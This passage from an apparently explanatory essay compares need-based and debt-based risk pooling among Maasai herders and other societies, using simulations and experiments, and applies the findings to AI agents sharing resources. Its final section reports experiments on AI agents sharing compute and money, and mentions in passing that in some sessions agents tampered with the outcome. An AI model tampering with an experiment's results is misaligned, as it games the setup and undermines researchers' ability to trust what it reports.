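| 0.7 to 1 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

That makes 56 of 264 settings, or about one in five. Debt-based giving had no meaningful advantage in any of them. In this model, need-based giving is therefore the safer choice for an agent that doesn't know what conditions it will face, though the agent would gain little from it in most conditions.

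The advantage faded as shocks became more correlated because, as the pooling formula implies, partners who are all short have nothing to share. Above a probability of about 0.7, both rules did equally badly. The Maasai went through something similar in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when drought and epidemics struck people and livestock together for 19 years and led to social breakdown and civil war. They call this period *Emutai*, "the wiping out". If identical AI agents run short at the same moments, their operators will gain more by making the agents' demands less alike than by choosing between these two rules.

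Disasters can also be correlated in space, meaning that they keep hitting the same place. Hao and colleagues separated this from correlation in time in a simulated network of 100 need-based herders with four partners each on average. Each 50-year run contained about 500 disasters, which the researchers bunched in time, in space or in both. Survival fell when disasters were bunched in time and rose when they were bunched in space. Even among herders with no partners, survival was almost twice as high under strong bunching in space as under strong bunching in time.

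The researchers attribute the higher survival rate to what they call disaster masking. Repeated disasters in one area soon wipe out the few herds there, so later disasters strike empty land while herds elsewhere keep growing. Because the researchers fixed the total number of disasters, each one that hit empty land left one fewer to hit the surviving herds. The rate is therefore partly an effect of the design, and it hides the losses of a small group that was hit repeatedly. Ties to distant partners helped when disasters were local, which supports the Maasai practice of looking for partners in a different landscape. When disasters struck everywhere at once, the layout of the network made no difference.

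### How much depends on the debt rule?

In an article by the John Templeton Foundation, Aktipis recalls that the team was "totally shocked" by how consistently need-based giving outperformed debt-based giving, however they changed the parameters. Changing the debt rule itself might have made more difference.

Transfers move cattle between herds without changing the total. If two partners have at least 128 cattle between them, the need-based rule always brings both to at least 64. A debt rule would too if it had no credit limit and allowed a second loan before the borrower repaid the first. Borrowers repay only from what they have above 64, so repayment would never push them into need. It would change which partner held the spare cattle, and so how individual runs turned out, but nobody would starve while their partner had cattle to spare. The disadvantage of debt in a pair therefore comes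 mostly from capped and refused loans rather than from repayment.

Campennì and colleagues give a slightly different explanation for the weakness of debt, which is that lenders permanently cut off partners who repay too late. But varying the tolerated delay from one year to 50 had very little effect compared with the other things they varied. If these broken ties were the main problem, patient lenders should have done much better. The ban on a second loan is a more likely cause, since it applies from the day of the first loan, however patient the lender is.

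This limits what we can conclude from the simulations about reciprocity in general. They show that need-based giving keeps more agents alive than a strict form of debt, but not that it keeps more alive than Thomas and Worrall's mixture of gift and loan. That mixture would probably perform much more like need-based giving because it still brings full help after a second misfortune.

The simulated herders are also honest. A debt rule has the drawback of denying help to some people in real need, but it also denies help to people who take and never give. When everyone in the population follows the rules, only the drawback appears. Later simulations, including those by Lightner and colleagues, added greedy and stingy behaviour.

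The simulations apply best to agents whose failure is hard to reverse, such as one that would lose weeks of unsaved work. In the simulations, a herd that drops out never returns, so a refused request can destroy a family and deprive its partner of all future help. An operator can usually restart an AI agent that runs out of tokens, which makes a refusal less harmful and probably narrows the gap between the rules. Cattle also multiply, unlike spare tokens and processor time, so a rescued herd may grow large enough to rescue others.

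### Why debt survives

Even if need-based giving protects people better, the Maasai and many others also use debt. The modellers think this is because debt suits needs that people can foresee. Cronk and Aktipis illustrate this with ranchers in the American Southwest, who call their mutual help "neighboring". The ranchers trade labour on predictable jobs, such as rounding up cattle for branding, and most expect a rancher who receives help to return it. When someone is injured or falls ill, most help without expecting anything back except similar help if they have the same bad luck.

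Campennì and colleagues add that ending a relationship over an unpaid favour makes sense when it is easy to find another partner for the same exchange, but much less sense when the partner's help might one day be vital. The Samburu, who speak the same language as the Maasai, avoid lending to brothers, in-laws and osotua partners because, as one explained, "you could not argue with them if they don't repay you".

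This argument is plausible, but the simulations don't test it, because all their disasters strike at random. Suppose two agents alternate weekly between having ten spare units of compute and being ten units short, so that one has a surplus whenever the other is short. Under debt-based rules, the first to run short borrows ten units and repays them a week later, when the other needs them. Under need-based rules, the agents give each other the same amounts at the same times, without any debt. Both agents always have enough compute under either rule, which suggests that when shortages are predictable, debt protects agents as well as need-based sharing does, but no better.

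Predictability helps debt-based sharing by making missed repayments easier to interpret. If both agents know that the borrower will have ten spare units next week, a missed repayment is good evidence that the borrower is unreliable, and the lender can reasonably look for another partner. After a random shock, a missed repayment may only mean that the borrower has had a second shock.

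## How do people share when losses are unpredictable?

Simulated herders follow whichever rule a modeller gives them, so to learn which rules real people follow, researchers have to watch what people give, to whom and when. The Human Generosity Project, which Cronk and Aktipis lead, has studied 12 societies, including the Maasai, American ranchers and Fijian villagers who fish and farm. *In Case of Apocalypse, Follow These 7 Steps* reports that the project's researchers kept finding people who gave to those in need without expecting a return, as in osotua and a Fijian custom called *kerekere*. This differs from reciprocity, which has long been the standard explanation for cooperation between unrelated people.

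ASU News reported in *Helping each other to avoid and recover from disaster* (2021) that the successful systems had seven principles in common. Some match the need-based rules. Under others, members agree on what counts as a need and accept that the shared resources are for unpredictable events. A list drawn from successful systems can't show that other systems failed because they lacked these principles. People may also describe a norm that they don't follow. Cronk found that Maasai parents in one part of Kenya say they prefer sons but take better care of their daughters. He therefore tested whether osotua affects what people do with money.

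### Osotua in experiments

In *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game*, Cronk (2007) had 50 pairs of Maasai men in Kenya play for real money. Each man received 100 shillings, about a day's wage. The first player could give any part of his money to an anonymous second player in a town about 15 km away, and Cronk tripled the amount. The second player could then return as much as he liked. For half of the pairs, Cronk added the sentence "This is an osotua game" to the instructions.

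The sentence made the players less generous. On average, they gave 28.2% of what they had, compared with 35.3% in the ordinary game, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. First players also expected less in return, 64 shillings instead of about 90.

Cronk argues that first players' smaller gifts in the osotua game don't mean the men trusted each other less. Both players started with the same amount and neither was short of money, so a need-based norm gave them little reason to transfer any. In the ordinary game, men who gave more expected more back, as investors would. In the osotua game, the link between giving and expected return was weak, and second players returned a larger share to men who had given less, perhaps because a small gift looked like a sign of need. The evidence is modest, since each version had only 25 pairs and the fall in first players' gifts was not statistically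 significant on its own.

The osotua sentence also cost the players money. Each shilling given became three, so giving less left a pair with less in total. The average pair ended up with 276 shillings in the ordinary game and about 262 in the osotua game. People who transfer resources only to meet needs will miss some transfers that would make the group richer.

The trust game involved no need, so it couldn't show how people respond to need. Lightner and colleagues tested this with 218 Maasai in northern Tanzania. They asked each participant to imagine owning 20 cows and receiving a request from an osotua partner. For 116 participants, chosen at random, the partner was short of resources after a drought. For the rest, he wanted cattle to pay bridewealth for a second wife.

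Participants offered an average of 2.8 cows after the drought and 2.4 for the bridewealth, a difference of just over a quarter of a standard deviation. Need therefore had a small effect on how much people offered. It had almost no effect on whether they offered anything, since only one of the 218 refused. The cows were imaginary, though, so participants lost nothing by offering them.

The Tanzanian results seem to conflict with what Cronk heard in Kenya, where one man called it unthinkable to lie to an osotua partner to get a gift. Lightner and colleagues suggest that the Kenyan group may be stricter about need because it is exceptionally poor. But the two attitudes are also compatible, because a man who openly requests bridewealth is asking his partner to accept a broader definition of need, not lying about a drought.

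Lightner and colleagues also asked participants to name the people with whom they had the most osotua. Those who named more partners reported less food insecurity, and scores averaged 0.075 points lower for each additional partner. Osotua may have protected them, or people with little to give may attract fewer partners. The researchers argue against the second explanation by noting that many partnerships begin in childhood or pass from parent to child, but they concede that wealth passes from parent to child too. They also hadn't planned to test this link before they collected the data, so it is more likely to be a coincidence than a predicted result would be.

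### What changes when players know about need-based sharing

Even someone who prefers need-based sharing may hesitate to practise it with a partner who keeps accounts. Cronk and colleagues give the survival rates that make the 2016 herding simulations a stag hunt. The table shows a herder's chance of surviving for 50 years.

| | Partner gives according to need | Partner keeps accounts |
|---|---|---|
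| Herder gives according to need | 30% | 23% |
| Herder keeps accounts | 29.5% | 25% |

If the partner gives according to need, doing the same raises a herder's chance of survival by only half a percentage point. If the partner keeps accounts, giving according to need lowers it by two points. Let p be the probability that the partner gives according to need. The herder should do so too if

30p + 23(1 − p) ≥ 29.5p + 25(1 − p)

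which requires p to be at least 0.8. A herder who is only 70% sure of his partner should keep accounts.

Common knowledge of a norm could provide the missing confidence. A norm is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. To test whether common knowledge would change behaviour, Cronk and colleagues recruited 198 students at Rutgers University to play a risk-pooling game in anonymous pairs. They played four rounds of 20 periods, with a new partner each round. Each player managed a resource that grew, shrank at random and could be harvested for money. A player whose stock stayed below a minimum for three periods in a row dropped out of the round. Players could see each other's stocks, ask for help and decide how to respond to requests.

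Forty students started the game without reading anything about sharing. The other 158 first read a text about either osotua or hay sharing among ranchers in Nevada. For about half of these readers, the experimenters also named the game after the system in the text. Neither which text they read nor the game's name made a significant difference to the results, so the researchers grouped all the readers together and compared them with the 40 non-readers. The effects below are all increases, measured in standard deviations.

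| Behaviour | Effect of reading about need-based sharing |
|---|---|
| Average amount given | 0.65 |
| Number of requests granted | 0.60 |
| Giving again before the partner has repaid | 0.46 |
| Gap between total given and total received | 0.45 |
| Asking again before repaying | 0.44 |
| Average amount requested | 0.13 |
| Number of requests | 0.13 |

The last two effects were not statistically significant, and the effect on the gap between giving and receiving was not significant after a strict correction for testing seven outcomes. Reading about need-based sharing made players more willing to give, and to give repeatedly, but had little effect on how often they asked or how much they asked for. The researchers suggest that the requests were driven by random losses, which were the same for everyone.

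Readers didn't survive longer than non-readers. More than half of the players in both groups survived all 80 periods, which left little room for improvement, so the experiment provides almost no evidence on whether need-based sharing protects people better.

It also doesn't isolate the effect of common knowledge. In every pair, either both players had read a text or neither had. A useful comparison would be with pairs in which both players had read the text but neither knew that the other had. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the readers gave more because they trusted their partners to do the same, because the text taught them a good strategy, or because they guessed what the experimenters wanted.

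Many people who haven't read about the strategy seem to have worked it out for themselves. The researchers saw this at the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, where visitors play a similar game with virtual herds. Most soon realise that they benefit from keeping the other players alive.

### Evidence that people give to those who give to them

The best evidence for reciprocity comes from food sharing among people who hunt, gather and farm on a small scale. Gurven (2004), in *To give and to give not*, compared four explanations of why they share:

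- Kin selection: people favour relatives, who carry many of the same genes.
- Reciprocal altruism: people give to those who they expect will give to them.
- Tolerated scrounging: people let hungry neighbours take food because defending it would cost more than it is worth.
- Costly signalling: people give food away to show their skill or their willingness to cooperate.

Only reciprocal altruism requires one person's gifts to another to depend on what the other gives back. Gurven found data for eight groups and calculated the correlation between what each person or family gave another and what they got back. For all foods together, the statistically significant correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.65. He found no such correlation for meat that Ache hunters in Paraguay shared on forest trips, or for turtle meat among the Meriam, who live on an island between Australia and New Guinea.

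Researchers describe sharing among the Hadza of Tanzania in different ways. Cronk and Aktipis write that the Hadza share food in camp without creating a sense of debt. Yet Gurven calculated a correlation of 0.46 between the meat Hadza gave and the meat they received, one of the strongest he found for meat. Crittenden and Zes (2015), in *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children*, also found that most pairs of children who shared food did so reciprocally, whether or not they were related.

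In *Reciprocity explains food sharing in humans and other primates* (2013), Jaeggi and Gurven combined results from 32 populations of humans and other primates. The average correlation between giving and receiving was 0.20 by their most cautious measure and 0.48 by their least cautious one, so reciprocity accounts for only 4% to 23% of the variation in sharing. According to UC Santa Barbara, where both researchers worked, the link remained after they allowed for other likely causes of helping. Kinship and tolerated scrounging had effects similar in size to that of reciprocity.

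Need also explains some sharing. Gurven reports that in several societies, families with more mouths to feed receive larger shares. Among the G/wi of southern Africa, families with dependent children get the largest portions of game and single people the smallest. But greater need doesn't always lead to more sharing. The Batak of the Philippines share with fewer households in the lean season before the harvest, when everyone is short of food. The pooling formula would lead us to expect this.

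Gurven (2006), in *The Evolution of Contingent Cooperation*, examined two groups more closely, using records of 380 food distributions among 23 Ache households and 141 among the Hiwi of Venezuela. He controlled for kinship and the distance between homes, since relatives and neighbours might share often without keeping track. For every kilogram of meat a Hiwi family gave another, it got back about 0.69 kilograms. For roots, fruits and other foods, it got back only 0.08, too little to distinguish from chance.

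These exchanges were reciprocal but uneven. Among the Ache, families that produced a lot of food tended to give more than they received, and families that produced little tended to do the opposite. Gurven suggests that productive families may give more as insurance, which they will need only when someone falls ill or gets hurt.

The results give mixed support to the idea that people keep accounts for predictable needs and help freely when luck is involved. The Ache fit this idea fairly well. Gurven compared gifts in the first half of the study with return gifts in the second half and found a clear link for crops, which are predictable, but almost none for food from the forest. The Hiwi, however, reciprocated most closely in meat, even though their hunters come home with nothing about 65% of the time, compared with 40% for the Ache. Gurven thinks Hiwi families may tolerate imbalance less because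 they depend less on one another to produce food.

People may also share based on effort rather than output. Hiwi families that spent more hours foraging received more food from others, even after Gurven controlled for how much they brought home. Someone who rewards effort can insure a neighbour against bad luck without rewarding laziness. The Ache data showed no such pattern, but they covered only the time men spent in the forest, and game supplied less than 10% of the calories eaten at the settlement.

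### How much of a loss do neighbours absorb?

Economists measure risk sharing by what happens to a household's consumption when its income falls. If a village insured everyone fully, each household's consumption would rise and fall with the village average. Its own income would make no further difference. A common test estimates

change in a household's consumption = a × change in village consumption + b × change in its own income

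Full insurance implies that b is 0. If households shared nothing and had no savings or credit, b would be 1.

In *Risk and Insurance in Village India* (1994), Robert Townsend applied this approach to ten years of data from three poor farming villages in southern India. He rejected the hypothesis of full insurance, but his estimates of b were no higher than about 0.14, meaning that when a household lost 100 rupees of income and the rest of the village did not, its consumption fell by at most about 14 rupees. In one of the villages, landless households were less well insured than their neighbours. Martin Ravallion and Shubham Chaudhuri later reanalysed the data and found that consumption followed income considerably more closely than Townsend had estimated.

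A low value of b doesn't prove that neighbours helped, because a household can also use its savings or sell grain. Christopher Udry studied the help directly in a survey of about 200 households in four villages in northern Nigeria, where nearly all loans were between relatives or neighbours. *Credit Markets in Northern Nigeria* (1990) reported that lucky borrowers repaid on average about 20% more than they had borrowed, while those who had suffered a shock repaid slightly less. Repayment also depended on the lender's luck, with unlucky lenders getting back about 12% more than they had lent and lucky ones about 5% less. *Risk and Insurance in a Rural Credit Market* (1994) showed that these flexible loans pooled risk but did not provide full insurance.

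Marcel Fafchamps and Susan Lund interviewed 206 households three times over nine months for *Risk-sharing networks in rural Philippines* (2003). After a shock, households received more gifts and informal loans, but hardly changed how much livestock or grain they sold. The help came mainly from friends and relatives, and households did not pool risk across the whole village. The loans usually carried no interest and had flexible terms. Households received much more help after some kinds of shock than after others.

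These loans are much closer to Thomas and Worrall's mixture of gift and loan than to the strict debt in the herding simulations. Comparing need-based transfers only with strict debt therefore leaves out a common way people share risk.

### Why the evidence often fits both norms

Need-based giving can look reciprocal even if nobody keeps accounts. Suppose two close friends often ask each other for help, and over 20 years one gives 11 cattle and the other gives nine. Two acquaintances rarely ask, and over the same period one gives two cattle and the other gives one. Each person gives only when the other is short, yet a researcher who compares the pairs will find that people who give more also receive more. Gurven's adjustments for kinship and distance remove some of this correlation, but not the part due to friendship.

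Loans can also look like need-based gifts if researchers stop watching too soon. Gurven's Ache data cover 55 days spread over a few months, while a return gift between osotua partners may come decades later. The Tanzanian Maasai have a saying that a cow given in osotua will someday come back, and Lightner and colleagues were told that the return might come from a different partner. Givers can expect such a return under a need-based norm as long as they have no claim to it.

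Punishment makes the explanations still harder to tell apart. Stevens and Cushman (2004), replying to Gurven, argue that sharing enforced by social norms and punishment fits reciprocal altruism and tolerated scrounging equally well. If neighbours shun anyone who refuses to share, an observer who sees a family hand over food can't tell whether it expects help later or would rather lose the food than be shunned.

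The norms predict different behavior both when a second misfortune strikes before the recipient has returned anything and when neither partner is short during a run of good years.

| Rule | After a second misfortune | In later good years |
|---|---|---|
| Need-based transfer | The partner helps again | The recipient returns nothing |
| Strict debt | The partner refuses | The recipient repays the loan |
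| Mixture of gift and loan | The partner helps again | The recipient makes small repayments |

Researchers need to observe both whether people help after a second misfortune and whether recipients repay in good years. Help after a second misfortune rules out strict debt, but it could reflect either a purely need-based norm or the mixture. If recipients repay in good years, the norm isn't purely need-based, though either kind of loan remains possible. The Rutgers students who gave again before their partners had repaid acted as a need-based norm requires, but they might also have expected a return later. Udry's borrowers repaid more after good luck than after bad, which fits the mixture best.

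Totals of food given and received can't provide this evidence, because they leave out refusals. Gurven reports that Ache who gave away a larger share of their food were more likely to get help when they were sick or injured. This is consistent with reciprocity, since past giving affected later help, but also with need-based sharing, since need-based partners may stop helping someone who has refused others without good reason. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to know whether the people who gave little had refused requests they could have met, or had large families and nothing to spare.

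An experiment can separate these possibilities by varying the requester's need independently of its history. One requester might be in serious need but still owe for earlier help, and another might have repaid everything but need nothing. The experiment could also vary whether requesters who gave little in the past had been able to give. This is difficult to arrange among herders, whose partnerships last for generations, but much easier with AI agents, because an experimenter can set each agent's resources, write its history and record every refusal.

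## How does cheating damage each kind of sharing?

Lightner and colleagues tested how much greed and stinginess harm need-based sharing by letting simulated herders cheat in both ways.

### Greedy requests and stingy refusals

The researchers kept the earlier model's herd growth, disasters and 64-cattle minimum, but put the herders into groups of 2 to 16. A herder whose herd fell below 64 asked one random member of the group for the cattle he lacked. If that member refused or had none to spare, he had to wait until the next year.

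Cheating depended on the probability that a herder with enough cattle would ask for more in a given year and the probability that a herder with a surplus would refuse a request. The researchers varied each probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, ran every combination 100,000 times and measured what share of the herders survived for 50 years.

Greedy groups, whose members asked for help every year whether or not they needed it, survived about as well as honest groups, as long as nobody refused. Stinginess lowered survival in groups of every size. When herders refused every request, only about a quarter of them lasted 50 years. Among generous groups, even greedy ones, larger groups survived better than smaller ones, so stinginess hurt them more.

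If everyone refuses to share, each herder is on his own and the size of the group makes no difference. A large group loses more from total refusal because it does so well when its members are generous, not because each refusal does more damage there.

In the model, a refused herder also cannot ask again that year. If holders refuse half of all requests, a herder who can ask only one holder fails half the time, while one who can ask four in turn fails only about 6% of the time, assuming all four have enough to spare. Repeated asking might therefore make large groups more resistant to occasional stinginess than small ones. This matters for AI agents because they can send a request to many others at once.

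### Why a refusal does more harm

A greedy request moves cattle without destroying any, and the giver parts only with his surplus, so giving never takes him below the minimum. Suppose the minimum is 64 cattle and two partners have 80 each. One greedily asks for 12, which leaves herds of 92 and 68. A drought then reduces the smaller herd to 48. Its owner asks for the 16 he needs, and his greedy partner, who has 28 to spare, gives them, returning more than he took.

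A refusal can't be undone so easily. Suppose a holder with 80 cattle refuses to give nine to a partner who has 55. The partner's herd grows to about 57 the next year, which is still too few, and he drops out after a second refusal. If disaster later cuts the holder's herd from 80 to 56, he has nobody to ask. His herd grows to only 58 the next year, so he drops out too, leaving both families without herds.

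Greed is harmless in the model only because greedy herders still ask when they are truly short. In a version where herders asked only when they had enough, survival was lower than under any other rule in the comparison.

### Should givers err towards generosity?

Lightner and colleagues infer that a holder who can't tell whether a request is genuine should lean towards granting it. He can make two mistakes, and refusing a partner in real need is usually much worse than giving to a greedy one. Let q be the probability that the request is genuine. If a refusal would mean losing a needy partner, and a gift to a greedy one brings the holder nothing, he should give when

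q × value of keeping the partner > cost of the gift

If keeping the partner is worth ten times as much as the gift, the holder should give whenever the request has more than a 10% chance of being genuine. The Maasai participants behaved much as this reasoning predicts, offering almost as many imaginary cows for bridewealth as after a drought. The Dobe !Kung, foragers in southern Africa, also behave this way. According to the researchers, they rarely punish able-bodied people for regularly eating more than their share.

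By the same inequality, generosity stops being worthwhile if greedy requests become common enough to push q too low. Generous givers may cause this themselves by rewarding greed. *Altruism and the pressure to share* reports a laboratory experiment in Tanzania in which people sent about 0.2 units more for each extra unit of money the recipient claimed.

### Could a greedy minority prosper?

The simulation doesn't test how a lone cheater would fare among honest herders, because every member of a group has the same probability of cheating. In a greedy group, each herder loses about as much to other people's greedy requests as he gains from his own. One greedy herder in an honest group would not have those losses to offset his gains.

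By a rough estimate, a greedy herder could do well. Requests in the herd model average about 12 cattle. If he obtained 12 a year from 15 honest partners, each would lose an average of 0.8 a year. An honest herd of 75 gains about 2.5 cattle a year from growth and loses about 2.3 to disasters, so it has only 0.2 to spare. The honest herds would shrink towards 64 while the greedy herder's grew. He would still give if asked, but a herder in need would ask him only one time in 15.

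A single cheat also loses less by refusing to help in a larger group. In a pair, a holder who lets his partner fail loses all future help, whereas in a group of 16 he loses only one of 15 possible helpers. But a larger group loses more if everyone refuses, so generosity may be the best policy for the group without being the best for each member.

A proper test would give each herder his own probabilities of greed and stinginess, place a few cheats among honest partners and compare how the two types do within the same group. It would have to measure wealth as well as survival, since a greedy herder gains extra cattle. It would also need several generations, in which newcomers tend to copy whoever has done well and occasionally try something else. If cheats spread from small numbers, they can invade. Researchers should also run the test in reverse, because honest sharing might persist once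 established but fail to spread among cheats. Lightner and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study whether their strategies could evolve over generations.

Aktipis has run contests of this kind with simpler games. In her "Walk Away" simulations, agents choose between cooperating and defecting, and some leave after a partner defects. In pairs, cooperators who could leave did better than every other strategy she tested, including tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move. Defectors won only when finding a new partner took little effort. In groups that shared the proceeds of a common investment, cooperators usually won as long as they left groups where more than half of the members defected.

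This is encouraging, but a Walk Away agent responds only to what it gets from the relationship. An unlucky partner who needs help three years running takes as much from it as a greedy one. If herders used this rule, they would abandon people in real need, much as strict lenders do. To avoid this, they would have to know which partners were greedy.

### When people can hide what they have

In *Need-based transfer systems are more vulnerable to cheating when resources are hidden*, Claessens, Ayers, Cronk and Aktipis tested whether people are more honest when others can see their resources. In their game, players manage herds, suffer disasters and can ask one another for cattle. Three groups of Americans took part: 82 people recruited online, 80 students and another 42 people recruited online. Players with hidden resources were more likely to ask for cattle when they weren't in need, and to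 leave a request unmet when they had enough to help.

These players had no long friendship to protect, so osotua partners might cheat less than they did, even if they could hide their herds. AI agents that have just met are more like the players in this respect.

The simulation by Lightner and colleagues suggests that the increase in stinginess is the more serious problem. A group that can make only one thing visible should probably show what each member can spare rather than what each member needs. Spare resources may also be easier to show, since an idle processor is simpler to observe than the urgency of a job.

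In the Tanzanian experiment, givers also sent less to their extended family when they could conceal their income. There was weaker evidence that they sent less to close family, and any fall in gifts to neighbours was too small to distinguish from chance.

Herders have fewer opportunities to hide wealth, but under a Maasai custom called *enkitaaroto*, a man could look poorer than he is by keeping animals he still owns in someone else's herd. Aktipis and colleagues checked livestock censuses to see how much difference this made. Among 183 Mukogodo Maasai herders in Kenya, the correlation between the number of animals in a man's herd and the number he owned was 0.984. Among 44 Karimojong herders in Uganda, it was 0.968.

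Neighbours can therefore judge a herder's wealth quite accurately by looking at his herd. But correlations across herds of very different sizes are a poor way to detect small deceptions. A herder with 70 cattle has only six to spare, and he could hide all six without changing the correlation much.

### Carelessness by those who expect rescue

Visible herds don't prevent moral hazard, since a careless herder really is short when he asks.

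Need-based rules insure only the part of a loss that takes a herd below the minimum, so the temptation depends on how much a herder has. Suppose that closer herding would cut the yearly risk of losing 30% of the animals from 10% to 5%. A herder with 70 cattle would lose 21 and have 49 left. If his partner gives him the 15 he needs to reach the minimum, he bears only six of the loss. Closer herding saves the pair about one cow a year on average, but it saves him only 0.3. If it takes labour worth half a cow a year, he has no selfish reason to do it.

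A herder with 100 cattle would still have 70 after losing 30%, so he would get no help and has good reason to be careful. A herder with exactly 64 would get back everything he lost, so he has less reason to be. Likewise, an AI agent whose token budget only just covers its task has little reason to avoid waste if others will always make up the shortfall.

Debt better preserves a herder's reason to be careful, because a borrower who receives 15 cattle after losing 21 must eventually return them and so bears the whole loss. A stake in the partner's welfare can also help. If the herder with 70 cattle gives his partner's losses half the weight of his own, closer herding is worth nearly 0.7 of a cow to him, which is enough to justify it.

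Aktipis credits the Maasai norm of restraint and responsibility with limiting such carelessness. But neighbours can enforce the norm only if they can see how a man behaves, which may be harder than counting his cattle.

Hidden behaviour seems to limit sharing elsewhere. In *Structural Experimentation to Distinguish Between Models of Risk Sharing with Frictions*, Ligon and Schechter used games about dividing money to study why villagers in Paraguay don't pool risk fully. In most villages, players behaved as expected if people could hide their investments from one another. In others, they behaved as if the main obstacle was that people could break their promises, as in the models of Coate and Ravallion and their successors.

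### How debt fails

The obvious way to cheat a lender is not to repay. Under strict debt-based sharing, a defaulter gets at most his credit limit before the lender cuts him off. Under need-based sharing, a greedy partner can come back every year. Debt also discourages people from borrowing without need, since a herder who borrows today can't borrow again if drought comes before he has repaid. But each lender sets his own limit, so a cheat with 15 partners could default on all of them unless they compare ledgers.

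These protections also exclude honest borrowers. Suppose 10 of every 100 borrowers never intend to repay, and half of the other 90 miss the deadline because their herds recover too slowly. Lenders who cut off everyone who is late will exclude 45 honest borrowers along with the 10 cheats. The assumption that half are late may be roughly right for large loans, because a borrower with an average herd needs longer to repay them than the simulated lenders allow.

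A lender may also refuse the unlucky before they have borrowed anything. *No Evidence of an Effect of Resource Necessity and Unpredictability* (Munoz Castro, 2019) describes debt-based giving as depending on how likely the recipient is to repay. Herders with worse losses are less likely to repay.

Suppose one herder has 58 cattle and another has 40, so they need loans of six and 24 to reach the minimum. Each waits until he can repay his whole loan at once.

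| | Herder with 58 cattle | Herder with 40 cattle |
|---|---|---|
| Loan needed | 6 | 24 |
| Years of average growth before he can repay | just under 3 | 9 to 10 |
| Chance of no disaster in that time | about 75% | about 37% |

A lender who wants at least even odds will help the first herder and refuse the second, whose need is four times as great. A credit limit of ten also favors the first herder, because it covers all of the smaller loan but less than half of the larger one.

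Debt also makes stinginess harder to recognise. A need-based partner with a visible surplus has no good excuse for refusing, but a lender may cite an old debt, a late repayment or a credit limit, and others can't easily tell whether the refusal is prudent or stingy.

### Remedies and their costs

Cronk and Aktipis (2021), in *Design principles for risk-pooling systems*, list the seven principles that they think make such systems effective:

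1. Members agree that the pool is for unpredictable needs, not routine ones.
2. Recipients have no obligation to repay.
3. Members don't have to help others until they have met their own needs.
4. Members agree on what counts as a need.
5. Resources are visible, either naturally or because members make them so.
6. Members can decide which partners to accept.
7. The network is large enough for the risks it has to cover.

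Several of these principles limit cheating without anyone having to catch the cheat. The first reduces moral hazard, because members can't rely on the pool for shortages they should have planned for. The second abolishes default, but it also removes the reasons debt gives people to be careful and to ask only when they must. The third kept the damage from greed small in the simulation, because no request could push a holder below the minimum.

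The list contains no punishments. *In Case of Apocalypse, Follow These 7 Steps* says that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources inspired the list. Those principles include penalties that grow with repeated offences, but Cronk and Aktipis rely more on members being able to see cheating and avoid cheats.

People seem quite good at recognising cheating when they have the facts. Munoz Castro gave participants a rule and some information about events, then asked whether someone could have broken the rule. Participants detected greed, stinginess and unpaid debts better than exceptions to a rule about which resources were found near each other. Outside the laboratory, the difficulty is more often getting the facts, so visibility matters a lot.

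But visibility can discourage people who need help from asking for it. In *Social Observability and Demand for Transfers*, Fafchamps and Sadou Zouleya (2026) recruited poor residents of a large African city. Participants earned money in a laboratory session and could then apply for a payment reserved for the three lowest earners. The payment was about half of average earnings. In some sessions, applications were private. In others, applicants had to raise their hands, and the experimenters wrote their pseudonyms and earnings on a board.

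Making applications public reduced the application rate by 31 percentage points, even though the participants were strangers who didn't know one another's real names. The rate fell by another ten points when the money came from other participants instead of the experimenters. Public applications deterred higher earners most, as a measure against greed should, but they also deterred some of the poorest. Over the whole experiment, about one in seven of the people entitled to the payment didn't receive it.

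The herding simulation suggests that a remedy that prevents both greedy and genuine requests may do more harm than the greed, because need-based sharing can tolerate many greedy requests but depends on genuine ones. Showing what holders can spare, without publishing who has asked, would put pressure on the stingy and save the needy some embarrassment.

Publishing needs has another drawback. *More Satisfaction, Less Equality* found that people who could verify others' needs were more likely to meet those needs when they were high, but when others' needs were low, some used this to justify keeping a larger share for themselves.

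Partner choice avoids some of these problems, because people can assess a partner before they owe him any help. Osotua is permanent, so the Maasai have good reason to choose carefully. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that need-based systems might also allow people to leave partners who are greedy, stingy or irresponsible, but not those who are unfortunate.

Choosing partners carefully can still shut out the unfortunate. A herder with few cattle can offer a partner little insurance, even if he is honest. If everyone looks for the safest partners, the people most likely to need help may never find one, leaving them no better off than borrowers whom every lender refuses.

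## What do AI agents do when another agent asks for compute or money?

Unlike with herders, an experimenter can put one AI agent in need, give another the means to help, and repeat the encounter hundreds of times. Cassel and colleagues ran three such experiments with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each pairing, one agent held resources and the other requested them. Each model played both roles with every model, including a copy of itself, and both agents could see which model the other was. The holder always had just enough for its own work, and the requester could not complete any of its work without help.

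### Processor slots, test capacity and money

The first experiment used the two-processor cluster, where the holder's six long jobs keep the requester's six short ones waiting. The researchers told both agents to act as the situation called for, without mentioning sharing or competing. In sessions where neither agent tampered with the outcome, holders gave up an average of 21.9% of their jobs, or about 1.3 of the six. Cancelling one long job frees roughly enough time for all the requester's jobs, so 1.3 would be enough if every holder gave up a similar number, but the average doesn't show whether they did.

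In the second experiment, each agent ran a software-testing service, and the requester's twelve batches of tests needed much less capacity than the holder's six. Holders gave away some capacity in 80.6% of sessions. Of these 403 holders, 325 gave exactly 12,000 of their 48,000 units, the amount the requester needed to run all its batches.

The agents in the third experiment worked at two purchasing desks in the same department. The holder had $12,382 and a list of six items that cost $12,245 in total, which left $137 to spare. The requester had no money and a list of eight items that cost $1,987 in total. The researchers counted a gift only if it covered the requester's whole list, and holders gave that much in 11.9% of sessions.

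| Holder | Cluster: share of its jobs given up | Capacity: sessions with a gift | Budget: sessions with a gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.7% | 36% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 95% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.4% | 86% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 33.9% | 88% | 19% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.5% | 98% | 3.6% |
| Average | 21.9% | 80.6% | 11.9% |

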